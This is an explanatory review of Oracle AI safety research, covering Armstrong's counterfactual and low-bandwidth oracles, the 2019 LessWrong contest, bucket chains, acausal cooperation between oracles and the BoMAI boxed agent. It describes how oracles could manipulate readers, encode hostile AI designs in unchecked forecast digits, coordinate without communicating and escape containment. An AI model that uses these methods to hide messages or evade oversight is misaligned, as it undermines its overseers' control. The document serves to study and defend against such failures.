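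But somebody has to work out what would have happened if the oracle had said nothing. The commenter suggested issuing random predictions, deciding at random whether people read them, and recording the resulting state of the world and each prediction's accuracy. The oracle would then learn a causal model from these records. Mistakes in the model would carry over into the oracle's answers. In the simulation, publishing a forecast of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8. If the model estimates the forecast's influence as 0.5 per unit instead of 0.6, it will infer that the company would have earned (7.8 − 3)/0.7, or about 6.9, without publication. Erasures avoid this error because people can observe what happens without publication.

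Later researchers developed the idea into "path-specific objectives", which reward an action only for its effects along causal paths the designers approve. For an oracle, the designers would exclude every path that passes through readers. This removes the reward for influencing readers, but readers may still react to an answer in harmful ways, and the objective would neither reward nor penalize those reactions.

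Causal influence diagrams, which Tom Everitt and colleagues applied to question-answering systems in 2019, make these differences easier to see. Each diagram shows the system's decision, its reward and the relevant parts of the world as points, with arrows from causes to effects. The oracle can gain by influencing readers only if a chain of arrows runs from its answer, through the readers, to its reward.

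When people read an oracle's answer and then score it on the outcome, the answer affects the readers, the readers affect the outcome, and the outcome affects the reward. Supervised learning with independent labels has no such chain. Armstrong's design breaks the chain in one of two places. When the answer is erased, it cannot affect readers, and when it is not erased, the reward is fixed and so does not depend on the outcome. The direct-effect proposal leaves the causal links in the world intact and calculates the reward as if the answer had no effect on readers.

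Turner's objection adds an arrow from the answer to the scoring equipment, which means the answer can affect the reward without anyone reading it. A diagram without this arrow will show no incentive to attack the scorer, so the analysis is only as reliable as the engineers' knowledge of what the oracle can affect.

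## The 2019 contest for questions to ask an oracle

Both of Armstrong's designs restrict what people can ask. A question for the counterfactual oracle needs an outcome that a scorer can find while the answer stays hidden, and one for the low-bandwidth oracle needs a short list of possible answers. In the summer of 2019, Armstrong offered $1,000 on LessWrong for questions that would get useful work out of the oracles despite these restrictions. *Contest* offered $350 for the best question for each design and a total of $300 for other entries, mainly promising ideas that didn't quite work.

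To enter, people posted a comment that began with "Submission" and named one of the designs. They could enter as often as they liked until 31 August had ended everywhere in the world. Armstrong posted a few sample entries to show the format. In one, he asks a low-bandwidth oracle which of his friends will surprise him most in the next fortnight. At the end, he decides which friend did, and the oracle's loss is 0 if it named that friend and 1 if it didn't. He thought the risk was low because none of his friends was particularly important to the world, and choosing among so few conveyed only about three bits of information.

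Dai asked what entrants should assume about the oracle, including how capable it was and whether training might have given it an unintended goal. He pointed out that a judge with one prize per design would probably not give it to an entry that relied on an assumption the judge found very unlikely. Armstrong did not choose a set of assumptions. He replied that the ideal entry would be completely safe and hugely useful under minimal assumptions, but that an extremely effective question under stronger assumptions might also win.

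### Episode length and scoring

After reading some early entries, Armstrong began requiring entrants to state how long each episode lasts and how to calculate the outcome. The oracle runs once per episode and must receive its reward by the end, so if nobody knows the true outcome by then, someone has to estimate it. Entrants who wanted to use several oracles on one problem had to explain why that would work.

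This rule excluded many of the questions that people would most like to ask. One entrant proposed asking a low-bandwidth oracle for the most likely solution to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of other civilisations. The list of possible answers was short enough, and the entrant expected evidence against a false answer to accumulate over time. But astronomers might need centuries to gather that evidence, and the entry gave no date for the reward. Another suggestion was to ask which molecule on Earth first copied itself, and to check the answer in a laboratory. An experiment could confirm that a molecule copies itself, but not that it was the first.

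A more elaborate entry proposed bargaining with the oracle. People would send a copy of it to a distant spaceship, delete all the other copies, and promise to find the ship and reward the copy if its advice had helped. The reward would come only after humanity had grown too powerful for the oracle to threaten. This offer would work only on an oracle that cared about the far future, and Armstrong had introduced episodes to remove that motive.

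Another participant asked what was most likely to kill them in the next ten years: disease, accident, murder or "other". They limited the question to cases in which most of humanity would survive at least five years longer, so that the answer would concern only them. No one could score the answer until the participant died. Someone else posted twelve questions, including whether AI safety was solvable and how to win the prize. Armstrong replied that a low-bandwidth oracle couldn't answer any of them without a list of possible answers, and that unrestricted answers would be highly dangerous.

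Six days before the deadline, Armstrong (2019) wrote in *Under a week left to win $1,000! By questioning Oracle AIs* that some entrants clearly hadn't understood the designs. He reminded them that every question needs an automated way of checking the answer. He didn't apply this rule strictly to low-bandwidth entries, since both eventual winners rely on people to judge the results.

### Predicting work that people haven't done yet

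Dai's first entry uses a counterfactual oracle to speed up AI safety research. People ask it to predict the best posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research, over a period such as the next month. Usually they read the predicted posts at once. If the posts are erased instead, the forum carries on as usual for the month. A machine-learning model then compares the predicted posts with the ones that readers voted highest, and the oracle's reward is the similarity between them.

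Dai thought this was safe because people would read only posts like those they would have written themselves. He saw a weak point in the model that measures similarity. If the oracle could write text that the model wrongly scored as a close match, people would have to use a simpler measure. Another participant, Chris Leong, asked what would happen if a different AI would have written some of those posts to manipulate readers. Dai suggested having the oracle predict posts on a research team's private forum instead. He also admitted that his idea was close to Christiano's counterfactual oversight and asked whether that counted against it. Armstrong encouraged him to submit more.

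People could ask for the following month's posts as soon as they had read the first batch. With a 1% erasure rate, they would have an 89% chance of reading twelve monthly batches without an erasure, so they might get a year's research in an afternoon. Each batch would build on the earlier ones, because the oracle would predict what people would write after reading them. Its mistakes would also accumulate, since by the twelfth batch it would be predicting the work of people who had learned the previous eleven months of their field from its predictions.

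A participant known as cousin_it proposed a more general version. People commit that, if the oracle's answer is erased, they will write the most useful message they could send to their past selves a week earlier. They then ask the oracle to predict that message, which might contain scientific papers or the locations of disasters. He also mentioned lottery numbers, but no information travels back in time, so the oracle could only guess the result of a fair draw.

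A team that learns on the first day that its project will end badly may cancel it and lose the useful results from the first few months. One entrant therefore asked the oracle for both a message and a time to deliver it. After an erasure, the team records at the end of the episode what it wishes it had heard and when, and the oracle's reward is minus the squared error in the timing. Because nobody learns before the end whether an erasure has happened, the team behaves the same way up to the delivery time whether or not the message will come.

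Dai also suggested predicting newspapers, so that people could prepare for disasters, and a database of crimes, so that the police could prevent them. He warned that the oracle could not predict a disaster that destroys its scorer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will attack the building that houses the scorer, and that 80% of such attacks would destroy it. The scorer has a 60% chance of surviving, which is the 50% chance of no attack plus the 10% chance of a failed attack. An oracle that learns only when the scorer survives will put the chance of an attack at 10/60, or about 17%. Dai realised in a later exchange that such a forecast could still serve as an alarm, as long as people remembered that a predicted failed attack might well succeed.

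His most ambitious entry, "Superintelligent Agents", asks the oracle to predict what a committee of people would recommend doing next. A machine immediately carries out the predicted recommendation. The real committee meets only after an erasure, and the scorer then compares its recommendation with the prediction.

The committee can also recommend asking the oracle further questions. For example, it might ask how highly it would rate the consequences of each of 20 possible actions. If one of these answers is erased, people have to carry out that action so that the committee can rate what happens. Otherwise, the system collects all 20 predicted ratings and asks what the committee would do if it had read them. Dai compared the result to a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from among the better actions instead of always taking the one it rates highest.

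With a 1% erasure rate, at least one of the 20 ratings has an 18% chance of being erased, so the committee should propose only actions it would be willing to see carried out. The scheme also gives up part of what made oracles attractive, because no person decides whether to act on the answers. The whole system is therefore an agent, even though one part only makes predictions. Dai noted that the lack of a human decision was the only real difference from cousin_it's proposal, in which a person reads the message and decides what to do.

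### Crimes, bugs and flawed plans

Dai proposed asking the low-bandwidth oracle where to find evidence of the most serious crime that someone is committing or planning. Each possible answer gives a location and what to search there, such as the basement or the browser history. The police carry out that search, and if they find enough evidence, they search whoever it implicates more intrusively. The more serious the crime they uncover, the higher the oracle's reward. Dai said this could support "a minimally intrusive police state", perhaps to reduce the risk of human extinction.

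The reward doesn't penalise fruitless searches. If one house has a 60% chance of containing evidence of a crime rated 10 and another has a 1% chance of containing evidence of a crime rated 1,000, their expected rewards are 6 and 10. The oracle would choose the second house, and 99 out of 100 searches like that would find nothing. Subtracting a penalty for each fruitless search would help, but someone would have to decide how many innocent people's basements are worth searching to catch one criminal.

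The list is also long for a low-bandwidth oracle. A city with a million addresses and eight places to look at each has 8 million possible answers, or about 23 bits. If a randomly chosen search had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster, an oracle that always chose the worst answer could raise that chance to as much as 0.8%. Dai's evacuation entry could require even more bits, because its answers were sets of neighbourhoods to evacuate before a natural disaster. With 100 neighbourhoods, each answer carries 100 bits.

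Dai's "Bug Finder" works in a similar way. The oracle names a location in a program and a type of bug, such as a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data. Experts then look for that bug there, and the reward depends on how serious it is. Specifying one of a million lines of code and one of 16 types of bug takes about 24 bits. Another participant pointed out that existing software for locating faults could narrow the search first. If it left 1,000 lines and four types of bug, the answer would need only 12 bits.

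Searching for bugs seems a better use of the design than searching for crimes. Naming a line of code can't create a bug there, whereas suspects may react to rumours of a search. Experts can also confirm most bugs by making the program fail. But a bug the oracle finds is as useful to an attacker as to the program's owner, and Dai listed both uses.

A participant posting as William_S proposed using the oracle to find problems with a plan for building a safe AI. People list lines of thought that might expose a flaw, such as open questions and possible failures. The oracle picks one, and people pick another at random. They spend a fixed period on both and judge which was more useful, giving a lot of credit to one that reveals a fatal problem. The oracle gets its reward if they prefer its choice. This is Armstrong and O'Rourke's comparison with a random answer, applied to safety research.

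With 20 lines of thought, the oracle's choice carries only a little over 4 bits, and people wrote all the options, so the answer itself is unlikely to be dangerous. The reward is less well chosen, because it depends only on whether the oracle's choice beats a random one. Suppose only the best line of thought would expose a fatal flaw. If the oracle picks that one, it always wins. If it picks the second best, it still wins about 95% of the time, losing only when the random choice from the other 19 is the best one. The oracle therefore has little reason to distinguish a fatal flaw from a moderately interesting problem. Rewarding it by how much more useful its choice was would correct this.

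A similar entry proposed asking the oracle which paragraph of a safety proposal most deserved further thought. The entry's author acknowledged that the oracle might do well by picking paragraphs that only seemed to produce insight.

Another entrant tried to keep the oracle's answer from influencing the judges. The oracle ranks a million possible experiments by how much practical knowledge they would produce. A program picks three at random, and people carry them out without knowing how the oracle ranked them. The oracle gets its reward if a panel of experts puts the three in the same order. The program then reveals the oracle's ten highest-ranked experiments and deletes the rest of the ranking.

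The concealment works, but the test rarely covers the experiments the oracle ranks highest, which are the ones that matter. The chance that three random experiments include any of its top ten is about 1 in 33,000, so the oracle could put ten dangerous experiments at the top of its ranking and lose almost no expected reward.

### Iterated amplification with a counterfactual oracle

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, entered a scheme meant to produce better answers than an unaided person could give. It builds on iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal for training an AI to imitate a human who can consult copies of that AI on sub-questions. As the AI improves, the human gets better help and so gives better answers for the AI to imitate.

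Suppose a city asks whether to build a tunnel under its river. In Hubinger's version, the oracle writes an answer, and people usually read it straight away. After an erasure, an engineer has to answer the question without seeing what the oracle wrote. She can ask the oracle sub-questions about the cost, the traffic and the rock under the river, and the same erasure rules apply to each of them. A program then compares her answer with the hidden one. The oracle's loss is

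L = d(H(Q | M), M(Q)),

where M(Q) is the oracle's answer to the question Q, H(Q | M) is the human's answer with the oracle's help on any question except Q, and d measures how different the two texts are. Hubinger thought that a language model could already do the comparison.

If the predictions are accurate, the oracle's answer about the tunnel matches that of an engineer with expert help. The answers she receives likewise match those of people who had help of their own. The final answer could therefore reflect the work of a hierarchy of people, which none of them could do alone. In *Contest*, Hubinger said the scheme had a good chance of giving the oracle the right objective, but "doesn't actually work" because nothing guarantees that a trained system will pursue that objective.

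The scheme also breaks a condition that keeps the ordinary counterfactual oracle safe, because the engineer reads some of the oracle's sub-answers during an erased episode, while she is writing the text that will determine its score. Dai asked, tentatively, whether the oracle might then write sub-answers that made her final answer easier to predict. Christiano replied that each answer is rewarded only for its own question, so making the main answer easier to predict would not increase a sub-answer's reward. He added that an oracle that cared about its other scores would be a problem in any version of the design.

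Another commenter described an attack that doesn't depend on one answer helping another. The oracle could answer every question with a convincing argument that the reader should repeat that same argument. The engineer would read the argument in the sub-answers and copy it out, exactly matching the oracle's hidden answer. This is another self-confirming prediction, because once the sub-answers contain the argument, repeating it is the most accurate answer the oracle can give, even if it optimizes only for the current question. One defence would be to make people answer the simplest questions without help. The argument would then score badly on those questions, so the oracle should answer them honestly, which would provide honest help with the questions one level up.

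Hubinger suggested rewarding the oracle only when all the sub-questions were erased too, so that nobody had read any of its answers. The number of questions makes this impractical. If every question leads to three more, through four levels of sub-questions, there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 questions. Even with an erasure rate of 90%, at which people would get to read only one answer in ten, the chance that all 121 are erased is

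0.9¹²¹ ≈ 0.000003,

or about three in a million.

Dai objected that when everything is erased, people have to do all the work themselves. At an hour per question, 121 questions would take 121 hours. Six more levels would bring the total to 88,573 questions, or about 44 years of full-time work. The oracle would have to predict the answer of people who had run out of time or money, which would be of little use. Dai thought it would make more sense to predict what a few people would write if they just thought about the question for a while, and he couldn't see what iterated amplification added.

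Hubinger had also suggested making erasures more likely for deeper sub-questions, or giving much larger rewards when erasures reached further down the tree. Dai replied that these changes only approximated full erasure, and that full erasure wasn't worth approximating. Hubinger accepted Dai's point about the work involved.

Hubinger then returned to the original scheme but changed the loss. Each answer's loss would be its distance from the human's answer minus the average distance of the other erased answers in the same tree. If three answers had distances of 4, 2 and 0, their losses would be 4 − 1 = 3, 2 − 2 = 0 and 0 − 3 = −3. The losses always add up to zero, so copies of the oracle could not all gain by making people easier to predict. Hudson later used the same kind of subtraction for competing forecasters.

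But Hubinger noticed that the subtracted average doesn't depend on the answer that training is adjusting, so gradient descent would make the same changes to the system with or without it. The new loss would make a difference only for a system that was already trying to minimise it, and nobody knew how to produce such a system reliably. Christiano thought the discussion should start from what training would select, not from what would earn a high reward.

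### The prizes

Armstrong announced the winners in June 2020, in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, and apologised for the slow grading. He gave prizes to seven people.

| Prize | Winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $350, counterfactual oracle | Wei Dai | The most useful suggestions for automating or speeding up difficult human work, and an interesting idea for using oracles repeatedly |
| $350, low-bandwidth oracle, joint winners | Wei Dai and William_S | Dai's question about crime and William_S's method for criticising plans |
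| $150 | cousin_it | Finding the "bucket chain" flaw, which arises when the periods that different oracles predict overlap |
| $50 | Evan Hubinger | Using oracles for iterated amplification |
| $50 | Paul Christiano | A critique of Hubinger's entry that improved Armstrong's understanding of both Christiano's approach and his own |
| $25 | Gurkenglas | Using an oracle to see how predictable history was |
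| $25 | romeostevensit | A very thorough outline of issues around oracles |

Gurkenglas had asked for a graph showing how well an idealised predictor would do if it worked through the records of human history in order. If its errors soon levelled off, that might mean it had worked out the laws of physics and was simulating events. Armstrong found the idea fascinating but did not know how to make it work precisely. The outline by romeostevensit sorted questions by type, separating those whose answers are easy to suggest but hard to check from those where the reverse is true.

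According to Armstrong, the best counterfactual entries got the oracle to report what people would have achieved if they had done the work. This limits how good the answers can be. If the oracle could produce a better argument than the forum's authors would find, including it would lower its expected reward, because its posts would be less like theirs. It also has to predict their mistakes. When a newcomer to the contest asked how an oracle might study the importance of coffee to the American economy, another participant suggested comparing its essay with the best one an expert could write after an erasure, but added that this would give only human-level performance.

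Speed could still be very valuable. If a research field needed twenty years to solve a problem and had only five, reading its future work early might let it finish in time, even if every idea came from humans. But the oracle would need to predict original research in detail, including the results of experiments nobody had run. A system that could do this could probably do much of the research itself, and Dai's question would use it to imitate slower researchers.

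Some entrants avoided this limit by asking for answers that a machine could check. One wanted proofs of famous theorems, written in a formal language that software can verify. Another had data on 100 mice with cancer, including each mouse's treatment and survival time. The oracle would write a program to predict survival, and its reward would depend on the program's accuracy and on its shortness, which would keep the oracle from submitting a copy of itself. A third suggested having the oracle guess the passwords of lost bitcoin wallets. Nobody would need to read a password, because software could copy it into the wallet. Armstrong accepted this as in the spirit of the low-bandwidth design, even though the number of possible passwords is enormous.

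None of these ideas won a prize, although they could produce results beyond human ability. If the question is about proofs or past data, a checking program can score the answer inside the box and end the episode before anyone reads it, so the designers don't need erasures. The entrant who wanted proofs worried that an oracle might exploit bugs in the checker, and suggested running several different ones. But few questions about politics or research strategy have answers that a program can check.

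Shortly before the deadline, Dai suggested that future contests should reserve some of the prize money for good comments. Entrants already had a reason to find fault with rival entries, but others had no financial incentive to point out flaws the judge might miss. He also thought it unfair that someone could contribute something important through criticism alone and receive nothing. Armstrong called it a good idea. Of the $1,000 in prize money, $200 went to criticism: $150 to cousin_it for the bucket chain and $50 to Christiano for his comments on Hubinger's entry.

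## Messages from hostile future systems and cooperation between oracles

cousin_it won a prize in the contest for identifying a flaw in his own entry, in which people ask a counterfactual oracle to predict the message they would send back after an erasure. That message is useful as long as people write it. If a hostile AI took control before the message was due, the AI would write it instead, and an accurate oracle would predict the AI's message even if the oracle itself had no bad motive.

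### How a message could come from decades ahead

Suppose a team asks an oracle on 1 March for the message it would write on 31 March if an erasure hid today's answer.

1. The oracle works out how March would go if nobody read its answer.
2. In that version of March, a hostile AI takes over on the 25th. It knows that the oracle was predicting a message, so it writes one that would persuade the team to build a copy of it, perhaps disguised as a useful program.
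3. In the real world there is no erasure. The team reads the predicted message on 1 March and runs the program, so the hostile AI arrives more than three weeks early.

If a hostile AI has a 1% chance of taking over in any month, a message drawn from an accurate month-ahead forecast has about a 1% chance of being hostile.

The danger grows when prediction ranges overlap. Suppose the team also asks an oracle on 15 March for a message from 14 April. An AI that would take over by 14 April could write the message the team reads on 15 March. That message would create a hostile AI in time to write the 31 March message, which the team reads on 1 March. Each further overlapping question extends the chain by about two weeks, and in *Contest* cousin_it warned that such messages could "colonize their way backwards from decades ahead". If the chance that a hostile AI arises is 1% a month, the chance over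 ten years is about 70%. If every message in the chain worked, people today would face most of that risk at once.

He thought the problem would be especially bad if the effort to build a safe AI depended on oracles, because the messages come from a world in which the oracles have gone silent, and that effort would be weakest there.

One precaution is to use only short-range oracles, and never to use one within the prediction range of another. But this requires worldwide coordination, and today's safety would depend on people still following the rule later, when longer-range oracles would give them more power. At first cousin_it concluded that nobody should use oracles that can give long answers. Dai thought this was too categorical because such oracles might still be the best available option in some circumstances, and cousin_it agreed.

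### A hostile AI that rewards the oracle

Armstrong extended the argument to oracles that forecast ordinary quantities, and called the result a bucket chain. Suppose an oracle forecasts a share price two days ahead, and a hostile AI will take over tomorrow. After an erasure, the forecast is still stored in the box, where the AI could read it. The AI could then trade until the price matched, or break into the box and give the oracle the maximum reward. It would do either only if the forecast contained a message that would lead people who read it to run a hostile AI sooner.

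Armstrong and O'Rourke's safety argument assumes that a forecast cannot affect the outcome after an erasure, but here it can. If forecasts typically miss by 10, the expected squared error is 100. With a 2% chance that a hostile AI will reduce the error to zero, hiding the message lowers the expected squared error by 0.02 × 100 = 2. Putting the message in the fourth decimal place adds only about 0.00000001. Rounding the forecast to whole units would increase the added error to about 1, which is still too little to remove the oracle's incentive, although it would be enough if the chance of a takeover were 0.5%.

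Armstrong noted two limits on the chain. The message must produce a hostile AI before the oracle's episode ends, because nothing later affects the oracle's reward. The chain also needs a hostile AI that would have arisen even if every oracle had answered honestly, so it can only make a disaster happen sooner.

Dai pointed out that the hostile AI would have to accept a loss in its own world to gain in another, as in a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. In the puzzle, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it expected you to pay on tails. Paying after you have seen tails only loses you money, yet people who are disposed to pay gain $4,950 per toss on average.

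A hostile AI that arises after an erasure is in the position of someone who has seen the coin land tails. Rewarding the oracle gains it nothing in its own world, so an AI that cares only about the consequences of its actions there would not do it. But the reward might take only a few trades, and with a 1% erasure rate, the world in which people read the forecast is 99 times as likely as the AI's own. An AI that chooses its policy as if the random draw had not yet happened would therefore have a strong reason to reward the oracle. Armstrong considered ensuring that future AIs are purely forward-looking, but that would require controlling the same systems people fear losing control of. The oracle needs no unusual reasoning, since it only responds to an expected reward.

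### Erasure insurance and other ways to break the chain

After another participant in the contest suggested taking stronger precautions after an erasure, cousin_it found a way to stop long chains. Whenever an oracle with a range of N days has an erasure, people stop using all oracles for N days. In the world that the oracle predicts, nobody then reads a message from further in the future, so only a hostile AI that arises within those N days without an oracle's help can write the message. When there is no erasure, people can use oracles as often as they like.

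The pause would be expensive for anyone who relied on oracles, so cousin_it proposed paying for it with "erasure insurance". Suppose clients lose $10,000 for each day without an oracle. A 30-day pause costs them $300,000, so with a 1% erasure rate, a fair premium is $3,000 per question. At one question a day, they would have about 100 days of service between pauses, and the oracle would be unavailable about 23% of the time. At a thousand questions a day, they could expect about ten erasures on the first day, so the service would hardly ever run. Asking many questions was also the easiest way to give a counterfactual oracle enough training, so pausing after erasures would conflict with training it.

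Insurance doesn't deal with a hostile AI that arises on its own within the prediction range. One participant thought that people might arrange to have enough power after an erasure to halt dangerous AI research. They would rarely need to use that power, but they would have to be able and willing to, because the oracle predicts what they would really do. The same applies to the pause, since the chain remains if people would give in to temptation and consult another organisation's oracle.

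Armstrong had several other suggestions, none of which he considered a clean solution:

- Each oracle could answer for a world in which an erasure also hides every other answer published within its range. Someone would have to identify all those oracles, and they would need to share one random event.
- Oracles could predict only a few minutes ahead. A hostile AI would then have to take over the world and reward the oracle in an absurdly short time, but such forecasts would be little help with long-term research.
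- Everyone could agree that no oracle's range will include a certain date. Earlier oracles would then be safe from messages from beyond that date, though not from a hostile AI that arises before it.
- A guard could shut the oracle down, without reward, if a takeover seemed imminent. A hostile AI would have to defeat a shutdown system that people had designed for a different, boxed machine.

He combined the last idea with rewards that arrive throughout a year but count for less as time passes. Suppose each week's reward counts half as much as the one before. After ten weeks, only about 0.1% of the year's total remains to be earned, so a hostile AI that took over then would have little to offer. If a shutdown cancelled everything earned so far, even a 1-in-500 risk of shutdown would outweigh that offer for an oracle that was already forecasting well. The rewards would have to be positive, because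 an oracle scored by negative squared error would gain from having its score cancelled. The steep discount also leaves the oracle with very little reason to forecast the later weeks well.

Short answers don't remove the problem entirely. Dai had suggested giving a low-bandwidth oracle a list of human-written plans and rewarding it based on how well its chosen plan turned out. Suppose one plan would expose a hostile AI in time to stop it, and the judges would later rate that plan 8 out of 10. Under another plan, the AI would win and set the oracle's reward to 10. As cousin_it noted, the oracle would recommend against the plan that stops the AI. This danger is milder, because the oracle can't describe how to build a hostile AI and can only favour one that is already likely to arise. The AI would also need a reason to reward the oracle after winning.

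### Limiting what any one message can do

Gurkenglas proposed letting people use predicted messages without reading them. The oracle would give a probability for every message that people might find after an erasure, and a program would draw a sample of 100. Even if about 10 of these came from hostile AIs, people could still ask questions about the whole sample, as long as no single message could affect the answer much.

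The technique comes from differential privacy, which protects people whose records are in a database. A hospital might answer questions about its patients with some random noise added, so that changing one patient's record barely changes the probability of any answer. Suppose that changing one message multiplies the probability of each possible answer by between 0.99 and 1.01. Ten hostile messages can then multiply it by between

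0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 and 1.01¹⁰ ≈ 1.10,

even if their writers cooperate perfectly. If honest messages in their place would give a disastrous answer a probability of 1 in 1,000, the hostile ones could raise it only to about 1.1 in 1,000.

This protection requires a lot of noise. Gurkenglas's example was to count how many messages sound panicked. To limit each message's effect to 1%, the noise needs a standard deviation of about 141, although the true count must be between 0 and 100. Allowing each message a 7% effect reduces the standard deviation to about 20. People could then usually distinguish a count of 10 from a count of 90, but the hostile messages together could double the probability of an answer. A larger sample doesn't solve this. About 1,000 of 10,000 messages would be hostile, and their 1% effects could together multiply an answer's probability by about 21,000.

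Differential privacy works for a total to which each message contributes a little. Most useful questions ask for the details of one good message, such as a proof, a research paper or the location of a disaster, and the method removes those details. Dai objected that it would rule out all his contest entries. Gurkenglas agreed that noise would completely scramble the messages for a human reader, and suggested asking for share prices and computing a trading policy that would make money even if some of the forecasts were fake. But traders who assumed that fewer forecasts were fake could take bigger risks, so the market would reward those who worried least about hostile AIs.

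A later comment on Armstrong's analysis described a modest question that remains useful even if a hostile AI might write the message. Suppose the message says only whether a research project will succeed within a month, and a hostile AI has a 1% chance of writing it. People ask whether the probability of "yes" is above 20%. The AI can shift that probability by at most about one percentage point, so a positive answer means the project's chance of success without a hostile AI is above 19%, and a negative answer means it is at most 21%. The AI can change the answer only if the true chance is already close to 20%.

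### Oracles that reinforce each other's predictions

Separately run oracles can also influence one another even if no hostile AI will exist in the future. The commenter on Dai's restatement of the design had pointed out that an oracle whose own answers are hidden during training still learns from a world that other oracles' published answers have changed.

A reader of Armstrong's later work described a more extreme version. One oracle predicts share prices, another predicts crop yields, and each simulates a world in which it gives no answer. Suppose both publish numbers that encode the design of the same hostile AI. In the crop oracle's simulation, people still read the predicted share prices and build the AI from them, and the AI then makes harvests match the crop oracle's numbers. The same happens in reverse in the share-price oracle's simulation, so both predictions are accurate even though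 neither oracle has tried to influence anything.

Honest numbers would be just as consistent, so this example shows that a dangerous pair of predictions can exist, but not that oracles would find it. The reader suggested that each oracle should search its simulation for any process with the same logical structure as itself and delete that process's output. With both sets of numbers gone, nothing in the simulation would describe the AI. Another participant objected that blanking one oracle's answer doesn't necessarily mean the other knows it is blank, and that the questioner can specify this only by modelling the other oracle.

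### Cooperation without communication

Oracles that do try to raise their rewards could cooperate deliberately through *acausal trade*. In such a trade, as the LessWrong wiki describes it, two agents each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it, even if they can't communicate or affect each other. The idea grew out of the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. Players who reason alike might cooperate because each expects the other to reach the same decision.

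In late 2019, Armstrong pointed out that cooperation between oracles could break both of his designs. Just two counterfactual oracles could do this. Each hides the design of a hostile AI in the last digits of its forecast, and that AI will give the other oracle the maximum reward. When an erasure hides the first oracle's answer, people probably still read the second oracle's and build the AI, which then rewards the first. Several low-bandwidth oracles could similarly combine their short answers, like the two 5-bit oracles discussed earlier. Unlike a bucket chain, which needs a hostile AI that would have arisen anyway, cooperating oracles could create one.

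Some made-up scores show the incentive. Suppose that, when its answer is erased, an honest oracle scores 0.8 and one with a hidden design scores 0.7. If the other oracle's design has led people to build the AI, however, an oracle that hid a design scores 1 and an honest one scores 0. With a 1% erasure rate for the other oracle, the first oracle's average scores after an erasure are:

| | Second oracle is honest | Second oracle hides a design |
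|---|---|---|
| First oracle is honest | 0.80 | 0.008 |
| First oracle hides a design | 0.70 | 0.997 |

The two oracles do best if both hide designs, but hiding a design is worthwhile for either oracle only if the other does too. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* calls an oracle causal if it considers only what its prediction causes and treats everything else as fixed. A causal oracle that expects the other to be honest will be honest too.

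Armstrong argued that building one's own oracle to reason causally is not enough, because other people may be less careful with theirs. If the second oracle uses functional decision theory, it chooses an action as though deciding what its algorithm will do wherever anyone runs or predicts it, and it can adopt a policy of always hiding a design. If the first oracle has the second one's code, it infers this policy and compares 0.008 with 0.997. Ordinary causal reasoning then leads it to hide a design as well.

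Building only one oracle, or using one erasure event for all of them, also isn't enough if the oracle isn't sure that people have done so. A commenter noted that the oracle could design an AI that searches for other oracles and rewards those that would have done the same. Armstrong replied that the AI would have to appear within the required time and the other oracle's message would have to go unread, so he didn't think the probability was very high at first. He added that it depended on how many digits the forecast contained.

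Another reader described a danger that involves no bargain. An oracle might treat its own choice as evidence about oracles that ran before it. If it gives a dangerous answer, similar oracles probably did too, which makes it more likely that one has already escaped and will free it just before its shutdown. Ending the episode early doesn't rule this out, because the release would come before the episode ended.

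### An oracle that refuses every deal

As a defence, Armstrong proposed an oracle that chooses its answer in two steps. It first works out what everyone else would do if its algorithm gave a fixed default answer, such as a blank. It then holds their behaviour constant and picks the answer with the highest expected reward. With the scores above, a second oracle that expects a blank from the first would score 0.7 by hiding a design and 0.8 by being honest. It is therefore honest, and the first oracle's best reply is to be honest too.

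The method's drawback is that it gives the oracle a mistaken picture of the world. The oracle chooses its answer for a world in which others have reacted to a blank, but they may react to its real answer. Another oracle could also exploit the method by pretending that it would hide a design whatever happened, or its makers could build it to do so. Armstrong's oracle would have to recognise this fixed behaviour as a strategy. He also warned that an oracle of this kind would try to replace itself with a different design, because refusing all cooperation often lowers its reward. For example, it would betray an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma.

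The method requires the oracle to know which oracle it is. If it thinks it might be any of several copies, it could reason about what would be best for all of them and start cooperating again. Armstrong thought designers could tell it to behave as if it were the oracle in this box, answering this question. A critic asked how that would work for a model trained on examples, since a distant superintelligence could be simulating the model with the same training data and question. Armstrong suggested giving such simulated worlds a probability of zero, but conceded that this would fail against an AI able to simulate the whole reachable universe. The critic answered that designers can't set the probabilities an ordinary trained model assigns, and that putting the instruction in the question doesn't help because the simulation can include it too.

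The defence also doesn't protect low-bandwidth oracles that answer in turn. Their reward depends on what happens after people read their answers, so the first can give the opening part of a dangerous message, predicting that the second will see it and have a reason to finish it. Both need only causal reasoning to do this. Armstrong judged causal oracles safe if they answer simultaneously, but that seems to depend on what each expects of the other. If each expects the other to supply its half of the message, each does best by supplying its own.

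*a note on misunderstanding the boundaries of models* cites the results on using oracles safely as an example of findings that still hold under their original assumptions but fail once acausal trade is possible. It is much harder to say how often such trade would be possible. Two oracles would have to predict each other well enough to settle on the same plan, and then encode a working AI design, or enough of one to persuade people to build it, in digits that nobody checks. Nobody had demonstrated any of this, but an oracle powerful enough to forecast a month of original research might be able to do it.

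## Boxed myopic AI: an agent sealed in a room with its operator

A hostile future AI could reward one of Armstrong's oracles because the oracle's episode stays open while events unfold outside. If the episode ended before the outside world could respond, nothing outside could raise the reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed an agent around this idea in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* and called it BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, and opening the door ends the episode.

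BoMAI is a reinforcement learner that could work on any task the operator can reward, but, like an oracle, it can only produce text. It was designed to prevent "reward hijacking", in which an agent seizes control of whatever supplies its reward instead of doing the task.

### Inside the room

The door locks when an episode begins. At each step, the computer shows the operator text of limited length, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to leave, the agent immediately receives 0 for every remaining step, and then the door opens. A time limit keeps the episode from lasting forever.

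The agent chooses its actions only to raise the current episode's reward. It can't affect anything outside the room until the operator leaves, and by then that reward is fixed, so it gains nothing by acquiring money, allies or weapons there. The room is meant to remove the agent's reason for wanting to get out, whereas the older idea of boxing relied on walls to hold a system that might want to.

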